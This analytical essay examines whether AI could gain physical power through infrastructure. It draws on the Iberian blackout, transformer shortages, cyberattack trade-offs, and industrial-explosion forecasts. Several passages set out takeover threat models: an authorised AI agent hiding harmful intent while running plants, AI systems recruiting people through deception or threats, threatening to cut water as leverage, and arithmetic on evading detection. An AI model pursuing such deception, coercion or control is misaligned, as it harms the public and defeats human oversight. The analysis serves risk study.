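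Power plants disconnected automatically because the voltage had risen too high. Some of them had been helping to hold it down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that plants producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. Four seconds later, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

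Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but that is meant for a shortage of power, and the problem was excess voltage. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage, but just before the collapse about 58% of their capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest manually and didn't have time.

The grid came back quickly by comparison. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had power back at the first substation by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse, through a line from France (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 4:00 (Balkan Green Energy News, *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss*). By 7:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95% of demand.

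Even in this recovery, some of the plants meant to start without outside power failed to do so, and operators had trouble communicating, according to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*. But most of the equipment was intact, the neighbouring grids were working, and nobody was trying to interfere with the restart. An attack might remove any of these advantages.

Broken transformers would take far longer to replace. Large ones weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers usually build them to order. In mid-2025, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years.

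Suppose a transformer supplies a city with 150 megawatts on average and nothing else can carry the load. During an outage, the city runs diesel generators at $400 per megawatt-hour. A 16-hour outage would cost about $1 million, while a 128-week wait for a replacement transformer would cost about $1.3 billion, many times the price of the transformer.

Most transformer losses would do much less harm, because grids have spare capacity. In April 2013, gunfire disabled 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout, and repairs took about a month. The danger rises steeply once a company runs out of spare transformers. A company with three spares might replace three lost transformers within weeks, but it would have to wait for a factory to build a fourth.

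No remote intruder is publicly known to have destroyed a large grid transformer. The Aurora test showed that badly timed switching can wreck a generator, so lasting damage to grid equipment is possible. But recorded intrusions have mostly caused stoppages that ended within two days.

### Speed, intensity and control

One explanation for this modest record is that the need for secrecy makes attacks difficult. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* compares cyber operations to the work of undercover spies. Both use an opponent's own systems against it, and both usually fail once the opponent notices, because it can arrest the spy, or delete the intruder's software and fix the weakness.

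Maschmeyer argues that attackers therefore face a trade-off between three things:

- **Speed** is the time from starting an operation to producing an effect.
- **Intensity** combines how badly each target suffers with how many targets there are.
- **Control** covers both the target system and the effects produced through it.

Improving one usually makes the other two worse, and an attacker can maximise at most two.

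| What the attacker maximises | What usually goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Speed and intensity | Little control, so the operation fails or has unintended effects |
| Speed and control | Effects too small to matter strategically |
| Intensity and control | Preparation takes a very long time |

Spreading widely can expose malware that was meant to stay secret. Stuxnet spread well beyond the plant at Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it. Malware can also escape its author's control. The Morris worm of 1988 was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted much of the network.

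Maschmeyer tested the theory on five major Russian operations against Ukraine and concluded that they had modest strategic value, according to Modern War Institute's *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*. The test was demanding in one respect, because Russia was a leading cyber power with years to practise on a weaker neighbour. But five operations in one conflict can't establish a general rule.

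Critics dispute how much the theory explains. Healey (2022) objects that it ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies that the trade-off applies whenever an operation relies on secret exploitation, and that such operations work less well for more urgent and important goals. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the slowness of US Cyber Command mostly to its organisation, which it inherited from an intelligence agency used to working over months and years. If so, some of the delay could disappear without new technology.

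### Cheaper expertise

AI could ease the trade-off by doing work that used to take experts months. BlueDot Impact says intruders spent more than six months preparing an attack on Ukraine's grid that took 30 minutes to carry out. It argues that AI is reducing the expertise and time such operations need. US agencies similarly warned in August 2026 about AI-written tools for attacking PLCs.

If AI cut six months of preparation to six weeks, an attacker could act sooner or use the same six months to prepare attacks on about four times as many targets. The attacker would still have to choose between speed and intensity, but could get more of either than before.

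Intruders would still risk discovery. Suppose they are inside 100 sites, each site has a 2% chance of noticing them in a given month, and one warning is enough to alert all the others. Their chance of staying hidden everywhere for a month is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. That would rise to 82% if AI helped them cut each site's chance of noticing them to 0.2%, and fall below 1% if defenders used AI to raise each site's chance to 5%. The result therefore depends heavily on which side gains more from AI and on whether discovery at one site exposes the rest.

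An intruder who wants precise control of a slow physical process, such as the Korean air-handling plant, also has to wait for it to respond, just as its engineers do.

The theory applies much less well to authorised software. An AI agent that an owner has put in charge of a plant, or an inverter maker's cloud service, would need to hide only a harmful intention, not its presence. It could spend years learning how the equipment behaves, with the owner's help, and then act on many sites at once. The spread of authorised AI control may therefore matter more in the long run than improvements in AI hacking.

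### How much leverage existing machines give

People who expect AI to gain decisive power without new robots usually assume it would have human helpers. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that a large population of AI systems wouldn't need their own bodies. They could make money and recruit people through promises, deception or threats, and those people could acquire property and equipment for them. On this view, the steps that still need a human limit remote control less than they seem to, because the AI systems could pay or persuade someone to do them.

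This argument is strong for tasks that need a few people for a short time. A stranger with a van can collect a parcel without knowing what it is for. The argument is weaker for a refinery or a chip plant, which needs many skilled people who talk to each other and would have to keep cooperating for years.

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the power to hurt works best when held in reserve, because a victim who has already suffered the damage has less reason to comply. An AI that could stop a city's water might therefore gain more by threatening to do so than by doing it.

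The threat has to be believable, though, and an attacker who proves they can stop a pump gives its owner a reason to disconnect it, as Braham did. Threats would work better where disconnecting would do the target almost as much harm as giving in, as it might for a country with millions of rooftop inverters that depend on one manufacturer's cloud.

The two company cases give mixed evidence about whether threats work. Colonial paid a ransom, but it was small compared with the disruption. JLR's attackers reportedly told it not to contact the British authorities, but it called them in anyway. The New York Times reported in June 2026 that the attackers never demanded money. The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026) reports that investigators now suspect Russian hackers, so the aim may have been economic damage.

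Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical that AI will gain power suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people and institutions let it have. They expect AI to spread slowly through safety-critical work, because organisations have to change and satisfy regulators. They also argue that society can limit the harm through ordinary defences and resilience, and that defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do.

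Past intrusions mostly support their argument about recovery, since most owners restored service quickly. Their argument about slow adoption applies less to intruders, who don't wait for an owner's approval before using an AI system.

Much of this disagreement is about whether attackers can stop equipment faster than crews can restore it. Suppose a region's crews can restore 50 sites a day. They can keep up indefinitely with an attacker who stops 20 a day, but if the attacker stops 60, the backlog grows by ten every day and reaches 300 sites after a month. The July 2026 attacks on US water systems were much smaller than that. Nobody has tested what a faster campaign would do, or how well owners could prevent repeat attacks by disconnecting the equipment.

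### Building with other people's hands

An AI can have something made by placing an order, without controlling a factory. Machine shops accept drawings online, and cloud laboratories sell experiments. The supplier's staff then load the blocks, change the grippers and pack the result. Building can therefore work through people's choices, as disruption does, but those people have to agree at every step, and any supplier can ask what the order is for.

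Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, describe how this could grow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year.
3. Microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

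AI could direct workers without any new kind of robot. If workers spend half their time finding out what to do and correcting mistakes, perfect instructions would double their output. A factory that runs one 40-hour shift a week could produce about four times as much by running all 168 hours. Together, these changes would multiply output about eightfold, so a tenfold rise is more plausible than it sounds.

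But the extra shifts would need four times as many workers and four times the materials. Many large factories, such as a refinery with ten people on duty at night, already run around the clock, so they have much less to gain.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, concludes from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. One factory that copied itself every year would become 1,024 factories in ten years. Today's growth is much slower. At 600,000 new robots a year, doubling the world's 5 million industrial robots would take more than eight years, even if none wore out.

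Full automation is the main difficulty, because the chain of 20 steps applies here too. If robots can do everything except fit seals, the number of people who fit seals limits how fast the factories can multiply. Each new factory also needs a grid connection, and an economy that doubles every year can't wait two and a half years for a transformer. It would have to automate and expand the transformer factories, the mines that supply their copper and the steelworks that make their cores.

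Raw materials could slow growth later on. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses limits from natural resources, but also the case for doubling times as short as a week and whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about affordable, reliable robots suggest a much slower start. The two views are compatible in principle, since even very fast doubling can begin only after the last human step has been automated.
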